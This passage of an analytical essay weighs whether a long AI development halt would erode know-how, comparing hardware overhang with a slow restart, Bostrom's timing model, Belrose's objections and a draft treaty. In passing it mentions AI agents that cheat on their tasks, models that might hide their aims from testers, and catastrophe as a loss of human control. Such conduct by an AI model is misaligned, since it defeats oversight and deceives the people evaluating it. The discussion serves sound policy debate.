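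A government could also ban people from using models for AI research. This would stop AI agents from keeping research skills in practice during the halt, but the weights would still contain the same knowledge and would be useful for research again when the ban ended. A ban on running the models for any purpose would do more damage, because it would also put the engineers who serve them out of work and leave nobody checking that the stored copies still worked.

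### One, ten and thirty years

The comparison below is a reasoned judgement, since nobody has measured any of these cases. It assumes that large training runs and the search for better algorithms stop, while chip production and ordinary use of existing models continue. The last column gives an estimate of how long a well-funded effort would need to build new models as good as those that existed when the halt began.

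| Length of halt | People | Records and models | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Most still work in AI or close to it | Nearly everything still works | A few months |
| Ten years | Many have left, but most are still of working age | Public records survive; company records are patchy; software needs rewriting | One to two years |
| Thirty years | Few experienced people still work | Papers and weights survive if people keep copying them | Two to seven years |

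The main loss from a year-long halt would be the breakup of research teams. Many of their members would spend the year on related work, as OpenAI's researchers did on a smaller scale in August 2026. Security rules had cut the use of chips for reinforcement learning on the company's Astra models by 59 per cent in a week, and about 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models. A worldwide halt would leave less related work to move to, but after a year most people could still pick up where they stopped.

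After ten years, people would have to relearn a good deal to restart. The estimate of one to two years is close to the time the American government needed to relearn how to make Fogbank, with some allowance for better records and help from AI. It could be too low if the companies had destroyed their files, or too high if the best agents of 2026 were good at rebuilding training software given enough time.

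Better chips would also reduce the need for skill in running large clusters. If the power of a chip doubled every two years, 512 chips could do the work of the 16,384 that trained Llama 3 after ten years, and a single chip could do it after thirty. If it doubled every four years, the work would still take about 90 chips after thirty years. A small team could then manage without the hardest part of the old know-how, unless it wanted to build a model much larger than those of 2026.

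The thirty-year estimate is the least certain. Its upper end is based on the roughly seven years between the Transformer paper in 2017 and o1 in 2024. People who had the papers should be faster than people who had to discover everything, but they might have fewer experts and less money. Much would depend on whether society had kept using AI models. If it had, engineers would be running them every day, and agents could read the old papers and code. If the models had sat unused on old drives, a new generation would have to get them running before they could help.

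## After a halt, would AI progress jump ahead or restart slowly?

The estimates of how long rebuilding would take after a halt of ten or thirty years assume that chips keep improving while AI research stands still. This assumption is the first premise of the know-how argument, but it also underlies a different objection to pausing, called hardware overhang. On this view, developers would come out of a halt with far better hardware, train much larger systems straight away, and make a sudden and dangerous jump. People who fear lost know-how expect the opposite problem, that progress would restart too slowly.

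### Would chips keep improving?

Chips improved for decades before AI companies bought many of them. But AI is now a major market for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. If a halt removed most of this demand, chipmakers would have less money for research and less reason to build factories.

The loss of demand for chips would depend on what the halt stopped. The blogger felipecalerof estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that final training runs use only about 10 per cent of the compute that goes into AI research and development. A ban on large training runs alone would therefore remove little demand, but stopping the search for better algorithms would remove much more. Companies could still use the freed chips to serve customers, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests enforcing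 a temporary pause by making them use all their compute this way. They would keep earning revenue and would still want cheaper and faster chips.

The investment company Invesco expects demand for compute to hold up even if work on frontier models slows. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* (2026) attributes growing demand to better models and wider use, and argues that wider use would be enough because the abilities of today's best models will become cheaper. But Invesco has an interest in reassuring its clients, and it was considering a slowdown rather than a ten-year halt. If models never improved, demand might level off once most of the people who wanted them had them.

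If orders did collapse, chipmaking skill could decay too. Making advanced chips takes much tacit knowledge, and a chip factory that laid off its engineers would probably lose know-how, as Lockheed did. The skills most at risk are those with few uses outside AI chips, such as joining processors to stacks of very fast memory. Most others would stay in use because the same factories make processors for phones and ordinary computers. So a fall in AI demand would probably slow the improvement of AI chips without reversing it.

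The first premise is probably true if people keep using AI during the halt. But widespread use also makes the third premise, that know-how decays, less likely, because the engineers who run the models keep practicing some of the skills involved. The know-how argument holds only if people use enough AI to pay for better chips but still forget how to build AI. That could happen, because running a model is different from training one, but it is less likely than either condition alone.

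### Two predictions for the same halt

Scott Alexander explained the overhang objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of a debate about pausing AI. In his example, a six-month pause might slightly slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers would have fewer large systems to test ideas on, but it would not slow hardware progress. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use six months of that progress at once. Gradual progress seems safer, because developers can find and fix problems in relatively simple systems before they build stronger ones.

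If a pause covered only large training runs, better algorithms could accumulate as well as better chips. felipecalerof adds that the prospect of a large gain would attract more money when the pause ended. Progress would then be faster than normal for a time, though it would not fully catch up to where it would have been without the pause. As these improvements accumulated, the limit would also become harder to enforce, because more people could afford to break it and each would gain more by doing so.

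The know-how objection and the overhang objection can't both hold in full for the same halt, because AI progress can't jump ahead until people know how to use the new hardware. Someone who opposes pausing can still raise both by applying them to different halts, perhaps expecting a jump after one year and a slow restart after thirty, or by saying they don't know which to expect. But they can't add the full harm of a sudden jump to that of a slow restart.

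### Doubling and halving

An illustration with invented numbers shows what decides between them. Suppose that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that usable know-how halves every five years. Halving means that developers need twice as much compute to get the same result. After t years, the net change in what they can do with the same budget is

2^(t/2) × 2^(−t/5).

After ten years, hardware has improved 32-fold and a quarter of the know-how is left, so the net gain is 8-fold. The same calculation with other rates of forgetting gives these results for a ten-year halt:

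| Know-how halves every | Know-how left | Net change with 32-fold better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 16-fold gain |
| 5 years | 25% | 8-fold gain |
| 2 years | 3% | None |
| 17 months (Lockheed's rate) | 0.7% | 4-fold loss |

The combined effect of know-how and hardware falls during a halt only if know-how halves faster than hardware doubles. If both rates are constant, a longer halt changes the size of the rise or fall but not its direction. A longer halt could turn a jump into a slow restart only if forgetting sped up or hardware progress slowed down.

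If all AI know-how decayed at Lockheed's rate, a halt would produce a loss. But that rate comes from an aircraft factory, and AI know-how includes papers and model weights, which remain when people leave. If a tenth of the know-how survived indefinitely and the rest decayed at Lockheed's rate, a ten-year halt would end in a 3.4-fold gain.

An 8-fold gain would equal about ten months of AI progress at the earlier pace. By the estimates for the years up to 2023, training compute grew 4.1-fold a year and better methods added another 2.83-fold, for a combined 11.6-fold a year. Even the full 32-fold gain, with nothing forgotten, would equal only about 17 months of that progress, because most of that progress came from bigger budgets and better methods. A much larger jump would require developers to spend far more than before, or to have kept improving their methods during the halt.

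Some people expect AI to jump ahead after a pause. A contributor to an online debate about pausing estimated that a three-year pause could end in a jump of about 32,000-fold. The contributor multiplied a factor of 64 from three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, by at least another 64 from better algorithms and by 8 from budgets that doubled every year. But Nvidia has brought out new generations about every two years, so three years of better chips would give a factor of only about 8. The total is also implausible because it would put AI further ahead than if there had been no pause. Three years of uninterrupted progress at 11.6-fold a year comes to only about 1,600-fold.

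The multiplication is also valid only if losing some know-how makes developers less efficient without stopping them. If something essential is missing, the result may be zero however good the hardware is. The impurity in Fogbank was essential in this way. In AI, the missing know-how might be how to make training software work across thousands of chips of a new kind.

Once somebody found that step, developers could immediately use all the improved hardware. Progress after the halt would then be slow at first and sudden later, much as Shulman and Sandberg expected if the last insight came late. Both objections would be partly right, at different times. But finding the step would probably take much less time than making a new discovery, because people would know that the problem had a solution.

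### What happened after other pauses

In 2023 the researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies, meaning cases where something outside a technology stopped its progress, an important input kept improving, and progress then quickly returned towards its old path. He examined several hundred graphs of costs, output and record performance from a database with 135 entries and a collection of 21 case studies.

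The closest match was the land speed record. It did not improve from 1939 to 1947, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. The Second World War turned factories to other work, but it also pushed engineers to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed. Speeds did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Even the most expensive of these cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, so people working on a more important technology might have exploited an advance like the jet engine sooner.

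Other candidates were weaker. Growth in the capacity of optical cables paused and then caught up with its trend, but for a technical reason. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, while the delayed generation needed three to work together. This supports the missing-step pattern but doesn't show what happens after a ban. Americans drank less just after Prohibition than before it, and Heninger found no usable data on the cost of making alcohol. A reader suggested the American naval build-up after the arms treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, but Heninger found the figures on fleet size unreliable, and a country at war builds more ships anyway.

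He offered several reasons why overhangs might be rare. Temporary bans are often extended, because the coalition that won the ban still exists while the banned industry has become poorer and less influential. When a ban does end, some rules usually remain. In 1975, for example, biologists ended a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments but adopted strict guidelines in its place. A ban also dispels excitement. Investors can return quickly, but researchers who have moved to other fields take longer to recruit again, and students choose other careers. Finally, a ban reduces demand for the input, which then improves less. Heninger concluded that AI progress after a pause was more likely to resume at its old pace or a slower one than to jump ahead.

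The hundreds of graphs without an overhang in his search are weak evidence against a jump, because outside pauses are rare and few of the graphs are likely to contain one. Among the handful that do, the land speed record shows a partial jump. His explanations are also about different questions, since the loss of researchers would make a restart slower, while the persistence of bans makes any restart less likely.

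AI may also depend more on its main input, compute, than most technologies do on theirs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. This length and the compute used in AI each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute pays for both training and the experiments that produce better algorithms, so growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. If they are right, a large new supply of compute would matter more to AI than better engines did to cars.

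Still, their result describes steady growth, when researchers could use each year's compute for that year's experiments. During a halt nobody would run those experiments, so when the halt ended, developers would have the extra compute but not the algorithms it could have helped them find.

### Catching up or resuming

Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of a restart in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). In the first, there is an underlying curve of possible capability, and a company that stops for two years catches up to that curve soon after it restarts. In the second, the company resumes where it stopped and stays two years behind. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two, but does not know where.

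Developers learn from each training run, which is one reason to doubt that AI progress would fully catch up after a halt. Stein-Perlman argues that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also speed up later progress by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and researchers, producing useful data and helping with research. A company that had halted would have gone without these gains, so it could not return to the earlier trend just by spending more.

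Growth rates from before 2024 allow a rough estimate of how much lost progress companies could recover. Suppose every company stops large training runs and the search for better algorithms for two years, but loses no knowledge. Without the halt, training compute would have grown about 17-fold and algorithms would have improved 8-fold. When the halt ends, chips provide twice as much compute per dollar. If budgets only return to their old level, companies recover about three and a half months of the lost two years. If investors immediately provide the budgets companies would have had without the halt, companies recover about fourteen months. The other ten months are due to missing algorithms, which more money can't supply immediately.

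Budgets could not rise so fast in practice, because data centres take time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time needed to get it running. OpenAI had compute worth more than $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. These delays apply to expanding a company's total stock of chips, so if companies had kept buying chips to serve customers during the halt, they could still move many of them to training quickly.

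A recent delay comes close to the catch-up model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. On that estimate, the company would make up more than nine tenths of the lost time.

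Rules that slow research itself have more effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to test a rule requiring companies to wait 60 days before using each new AI model for their own research. Under this rule, the model showed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arriving about four months later. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new AI model, but researchers can keep using a slightly older one in the meantime.

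Neither result was observed, and neither measure is the kind of halt the know-how argument describes. But the results suggest that companies can catch up on work that continues during a pause, such as algorithm research or chip design, and have to resume work that stopped. A halt to both training and algorithm research should therefore leave a much longer delay than Anthropic's six weeks, even if hardware improves throughout.

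AI Impacts points out that progress would jump only if governments lifted the limit suddenly or companies evaded it. A limit might end suddenly because it expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government drops it after a rival's success. If governments raised a ceiling on training compute step by step, companies would use up the overhang gradually.

### Starting a year late

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what a late start looks like when compute keeps growing. In his model, a laboratory divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at virtually all mental work. The speed of progress is

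productivity of research × √(share of compute used for research × total compute).

Research productivity depends on how capable the laboratory's current AI is. At full speed, the laboratory uses half its compute for capability research, and its total compute doubles every six months. If it waits a year, it has four times as much compute, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the original. With that share, it can repeat the original path exactly, twelve months late. Gan calls this the replay identity. The remaining seven eighths are free for safety research or customers.

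The identity illustrates both of Stein-Perlman's models. A laboratory that uses one eighth of its compute for capability research resumes its old path. If it goes back to using half, it has four times the original research compute and moves twice as fast at each level of capability, so it partly catches up. It would not necessarily make the jump that overhang critics fear, but it would need a reason or a rule to keep research at one eighth of its compute.

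Gan's model leaves out forgetting. Capability never falls, and research is as productive after a year's pause as before it. In one version, safety knowledge loses some of its value as AI becomes more capable, but knowledge of how to build AI never does. The identity therefore shows how much a laboratory could gain from waiting if the know-how argument were wrong. If the pause instead halved the productivity of research, the laboratory would need four times as much research compute to keep to the old pace. Research would then again take half its compute, and the advantage of waiting would be gone.

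Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate under any rule, which requires spending to keep rising during the pause. If compute instead doubled every two years, a laboratory starting a year late would need about 35 per cent of its compute to repeat its old path.

He then asks how a pause would affect the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He takes the main figures for his scenario from the AI Futures Project, which gave them as a worked example, not a measurement. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Some of the danger comes from using a capable model and grows with each month of use. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model and is the same however quickly the laboratory makes that advance.

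If safety research discovers nothing useful, a pause still adds a year of exposure to the current model, but afterwards the laboratory has more compute and spends less time at each later level. A twelve-month pause at the very start, when the model is least dangerous, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause after month 12.8 raises it, because the laboratory spends the extra year with a much more dangerous model.

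In the early pause, the overhang makes the world safer, contrary to what Alexander feared. This result depends on the assumption that an advance is no more dangerous when developers make it quickly. Gan notes that fast catch-up could add risk if hazard rises more steeply than speed. That seems plausible, because developers who move fast have less time to test each model before building the next.

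### Racing to avoid an overhang

Some people have used the overhang as a reason to develop AI faster. They argue that if developers always build the most capable AI that current hardware allows, there will be little spare computing power for a sudden leap, and society will have time to adapt. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used this argument in 2023 to justify his company's pace.

In their reply, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that using all the hardware would keep progress gradual, because intelligence may have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon design algorithms and chips that let a thousand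 faster AIs run in its place. There seems to be plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

They also point out that training can leave an overhang. If training an AI takes more hardware than running it, the same chips can run many copies once training ends. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and could run a copy on about eight, in which case the training hardware could run more than a thousand copies. This seriously weakens the case for racing, because the surplus appears even without a pause.

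Yudkowsky and Soares add that building stronger AIs sooner does not teach anyone how to make them safe. They accuse Altman of inconsistency because he later set out to build far more computing hardware. He could reply that hardware is not an overhang if companies use it as soon as they have it, but adding hardware faster would still work against the aim of keeping AI from advancing faster than society can adapt. Slowing the growth of hardware would reduce the overhang without a race to build AI. It would also make society less likely to end up with powerful computers but no knowledge of how to build AI with them.

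## If the know-how were lost, would that be bad?

The last premise of the know-how argument is that it would be bad to have the hardware for very capable AI when nobody knew how to use it. Society would mostly lose time. Rebuilding the know-how would probably take one to two years after a ten-year halt and two to seven after a thirty-year one. The halt itself has downsides too, but society would face those even if nobody forgot anything. The premise therefore holds only if a few extra years without advanced AI would do harm, which depends on how dangerous the AI would be and what people did with the time.

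### Risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delay does harm. He thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. A patient with severe heart disease may die during surgery, but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing if it goes well.

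His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that new medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, building it lengthens the average life when

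(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if x is below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33 per cent.

In practice people could also build superintelligence later, when it might be safer. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Roughly speaking, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would have benefited but die that year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

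| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense when the initial risk is high and safety research lowers it slowly but steadily. Waiting gains nothing if the research makes no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast.

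These waits are probably too short, because too many people die early in the model. Bostrom turns the 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. The actual rate is only about 0.8 per cent, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. Most people alive today are not yet old, so most of their deaths are decades away. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the same calculation with realistic death rates gives a wait of about ten years instead of eight months.

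### Five more years

Suppose developers need five years after a halt ends to recover lost know-how. About 4 per cent of the people alive when the halt ends would die in that time. The table shows the chance that a person alive at that point would live to benefit from superintelligence. For simplicity, it assumes that developers with intact know-how could launch superintelligence immediately.

| Risk when the halt ends | Launch immediately | Launch after five years, with risk falling 10% a year | Launch after five years, with no safety progress |
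|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 20% | 80% | 85% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 68% | 48% |

If safety research continues, losing the know-how would be harmful if the remaining risk from AI is below about 9 per cent and beneficial if it is higher. The effect therefore depends on why the halt ended. If governments waited until AI was reasonably safe, the extra delay would mostly lead to more deaths. If the halt ended because a deadline passed or a rival broke it, the risk might still be high, and five more years of safety research could save more people than would die because of the delay.

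Safety research might achieve little in those years, though. Bostrom expects it to go fastest once researchers have the finished system and can test it before release. In one of his scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent or less after that. He therefore recommends moving quickly until human-level AI is possible, then pausing briefly before using it widely: in his words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These rates are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, safety research would make little progress during years spent recovering old methods.

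How much harm a delay would do also depends on what medicine can achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. A halt that allowed specialist medical AI might bring such progress sooner. But Bostrom doubts that near-human-level AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials before they can reach most of the world.

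Even with the same average, the delay would affect people differently. A healthy child would probably survive a five-year delay and has the most to lose from a catastrophe, while many old or seriously ill people would die during it. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours earlier dates, since they have less to lose and often less time left.

### Whose interests count?

All these calculations consider only people now alive. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. In a discussion of the paper, he says he would not argue that this narrow view is the correct one, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

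In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that most people care about more than how long and how well they themselves live. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Surgery requires the patient's consent, and Haggstrom thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that analysing a patient's options does not take the decision away from the patient. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a government could not justify a launch by the calculation alone.

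Another objection is that Bostrom's model averages across people. He allows the risk x to mean the expected share of the population that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. One reader pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then just about pass his test, since that averages 42 years per person. Most people would find that abhorrent. Bostrom does consider people who value each extra year of life less than the last, which lengthens many of the waits, but his model still weighs some people's deaths against other people's benefits.

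Counting future people changes the answer far more. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people at a time, and that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second we delay settling them. He still concluded that reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years would lose only 1 per cent of even a one-billion-year future. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

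At that rate, a five-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one part in 200 million. Almost any useful safety research would do that. Someone who accepts this argument has little reason to fear losing the know-how, unless the loss would permanently prevent advanced AI or leave people exposed to other dangers that AI could have reduced.

The reasoning also has doubtful premises. Matthew Barnett, who wrote about long pauses for an online debate in 2023, noted that it treats two settled galaxies as exactly twice as good as one and existing people as replaceable by future ones. It also gives later benefits the same weight as earlier ones, and assumes that a civilisation which waited millions of years would be just as valuable to us as one that did not. The last assumption seems especially doubtful over millions of years, but matters much less over five. Even someone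 who gave future people a thousandth of the weight they have in Bostrom's calculation would accept a five-year delay to reduce the risk by one part in 200,000.

### Forgetting as a safeguard

People who want a very long halt have another reason to welcome lost know-how, which is that it would make the halt harder to break. A country that secretly restarted AI research would need years to relearn what its engineers had forgotten, giving other countries more time to notice unusual chip orders or a large new data centre. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined nuclear disarmament working in a similar way, with no need to guard the knowledge of how to build the weapons because nobody would fully have it.

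Losing the know-how could also make a long halt less oppressive. Barnett argued that cheap computing would eventually make a halt impossible to enforce without intrusive surveillance, and probably a world government. He estimated that about 10²⁴ operations might one day be enough to train human-level AI, and that this much compute cost about $1 million in 2023. If the price halved every two to three years, it would fall to between about $30 and $1,000 after thirty years. Governments would then have to watch almost everyone who could use a computer and knew the methods, which would be far fewer people if the know-how had been lost.

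Losing the know-how would protect society only partly, because papers and model weights last longer than people's skills. Destroying every copy would take the kind of surveillance that forgetting was supposed to make unnecessary. Uneven forgetting could be worse than none, because a small group that secretly kept its skills would face less competition when it restarted, and the rest of society might not understand its work well enough to notice the danger.

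### Knowing how to build AI and how to make it safe

A halt is most useful if safety knowledge grows while the ability to build stronger AI stands still or declines. Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would not work this way. Safety researchers learn by testing methods on models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would leave them only old models to test. In 2023 that meant GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already control fairly well.

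Belrose compares a pause to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and so worked mainly on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading centre for this theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. In Belrose's view, later progress came mostly from work on real language models. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. It made models both safer and more useful, so Belrose calls safety and capability research "almost inseparable".

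The years before 2020 are a poor guide to what a halt would be like, because researchers would still have the models that existed when the halt began. Researchers in 2018 didn't have GPT-3 to study, but after a halt in 2026 they could study agents that carry out hours of research and sometimes cheat on their tasks. Astral Codex Ten reports that participants in the 2023 debate expected a successful pause to ban new frontier models but allow smaller ones, at most requiring a regulator's approval. Researchers could then train small models to test their ideas. Belrose's argument would be stronger if the important dangers appeared only in systems much more capable than those already built. That is quite possible, since an AI might be able to hide its aims only once it was clever enough to fool its testers.

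Some of Belrose's readers also questioned what the later progress proves. They argued that rewarding a model for polite answers may teach it to play a pleasant character without changing what it would do in other circumstances, and that the failure of earlier theoretical work does not show that newer methods will control much stronger AI. These replies weaken the claim that researchers already know how to make AI safe, but they do not show that researchers could learn it faster without new models.

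If safety and capability research are inseparable, Belrose can't easily argue that a halt would destroy the ability to build AI if it allowed safety research to continue. Researchers who spent the halt training small models, examining how large ones work and correcting models' behaviour would practise much of what they need to build stronger ones. But a halt strict enough to make people forget how to build AI would probably also make them forget a good deal about making it safe.

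Whether safety or capability knowledge decayed faster would depend mainly on which researchers were still employed. If governments funded safety research throughout the halt, safety skills should last longer, because people would use them every day. If funding and public interest disappeared, safety skills might be lost first, because fewer people have them and, in Henrich's model of skill loss, small groups lose difficult skills sooner. Trained models also preserve capability know-how better than safety know-how. Engineers can run an old model to confirm that it works, but they can't use it to confirm that a safety method would work on a much stronger successor.

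Even well-funded safety researchers might slowly lose their judgement, as weapons designers did when they could not test. They could publish papers for thirty years without finding out which of their ideas would fail on a new kind of system. But a restart would probably begin with the old designs, because those are the ones on record. Safety methods developed for those designs would still be useful at first, and researchers would have years to test the methods while engineers rebuilt the old models.

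### When only some people stop

If one company or country stops, know-how moves to those that continue. Belrose predicts that the least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, and that they could do so remotely. Other researchers might work in secret, using data centres abroad. People elsewhere would still know how to build AI, so the third premise of the know-how argument would be false for the world as a whole, even if it were true for the country that stopped.

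That country could still suffer, because it would have fewer experts to check a rival's claims, write sensible rules or defend against foreign AI systems. But it could recover faster than a world in which everyone had stopped, because it could hire people from abroad, download foreign models and read foreign papers. American reactor builders had this kind of help after their long gap. A hostile rival might refuse to share its newest methods, but it would struggle to keep them all secret for long.

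Moving know-how can be worse than losing it. A worldwide loss delays dangerous AI along with useful AI, but a transfer to less careful developers may delay neither. It is uncertain how much less careful they would be. Some countries that stayed out of a pause might have good safety rules, and researchers who moved there would also bring safety skills. Still, people who support a pause are probably less likely to leave than people who resent it, so Belrose's prediction about who would go seems reasonable.

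A short halt by the leading company is less likely to do this damage. Bostrom finds it attractive for a company to use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a halt needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. He puts the lead at only a few months, which is far too short for much know-how to be lost.

A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom worries that an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian to military laboratories. The know-how would survive there with less public oversight and perhaps a greater emphasis on weapons. An international ban without such exemptions would avoid this, but if some countries refused to join or cheated, the remaining know-how would be concentrated in the least cooperative countries. Losing the know-how worldwide would therefore require a degree of cooperation that Belrose considers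 very unlikely.

### Would a temporary halt end?

One attraction of a halt is that people can change their minds. If they stop now, they can still build superintelligence later, but if they build it now and it goes wrong, they may be unable to undo it. This makes waiting valuable while they are still learning about the risks. Losing the know-how would make waiting less valuable because it would add years to a restart, but politics could prevent a restart altogether.

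In 2023, Barnett put the chance of legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at 10 to 50 per cent. Governments might ban it openly, keep extending a temporary pause, or set safety standards that nobody could meet. The last two could happen without anyone planning a permanent ban. He doubted that developers could prove within decades that an AI was not hiding its intentions, if the law required such proof. The longer the halt lasted, the more people might also fear a sudden jump when it ended.

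Barnett's historical examples include both temporary and lasting restrictions. The United States lifted a 2014 moratorium on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but bans on human cloning have lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of its plan to close all its reactors. Barnett also says the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests became permanent, but this is only partly right. Testing resumed, and the lasting ban on tests above ground came with a treaty in 1963.

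Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, including a permanent halt. Another is that a pause comes too early, so people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. He also warns of an economic slump that makes countries more hostile to one another, a powerful enforcement apparatus that leads towards totalitarian rule, and longer exposure to existing AI and other dangers that better AI could have reduced. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, so the number of risks is weak evidence against pausing.

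Bostrom suggests that a halt could become permanent even if most people always intended to end it. The people who decide may usually be healthy and not very old, so waiting a few more decades suits them. By then, similar people are in charge and have the same reason to wait. He thinks competition between countries would probably prevent this, but a single international authority might postpone the decision indefinitely.

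The danger of a permanent halt can be compared with the danger of AI. Suppose a halt would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, but if it became permanent, people would lose the benefits of advanced AI altogether. Even if that loss were as bad as extinction, the halt would be worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below about 11 per cent. At that level, the chance of avoiding both outcomes would be 0.89 × 0.90, or about 80 per cent, the same as without a halt. For most people, a permanent halt would be much less bad than extinction because they would go on living ordinary lives, so they could accept a higher chance of it.

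Lost know-how would add little to that chance by itself, because a society that wanted AI could recover the knowledge within years. It could have a larger effect through politics. After thirty years, few AI researchers would be left to campaign for a restart, and a government would have to pay for years of relearning before it saw any benefit. If few people knew how to build AI or still wanted it, a ban might be enforceable without the police state that Barnett's critics in the 2023 debate doubted people would accept.

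## Which kinds of halt would keep the knowledge, and which would not?

The skills people would lose during a halt depend on what it stops. Most proposals leave existing models in use. As 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out, companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow while businesses found new uses for ChatGPT and researchers kept studying it. The proposals differ far more in how much training and research they would allow.

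### Limiting training and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

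The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using older models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored data centre.

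The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on hardware would fail without such restrictions. They rely on the estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. After four years of improvement at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. Eventually consumer computers, which governments might be unable to monitor, would be enough.

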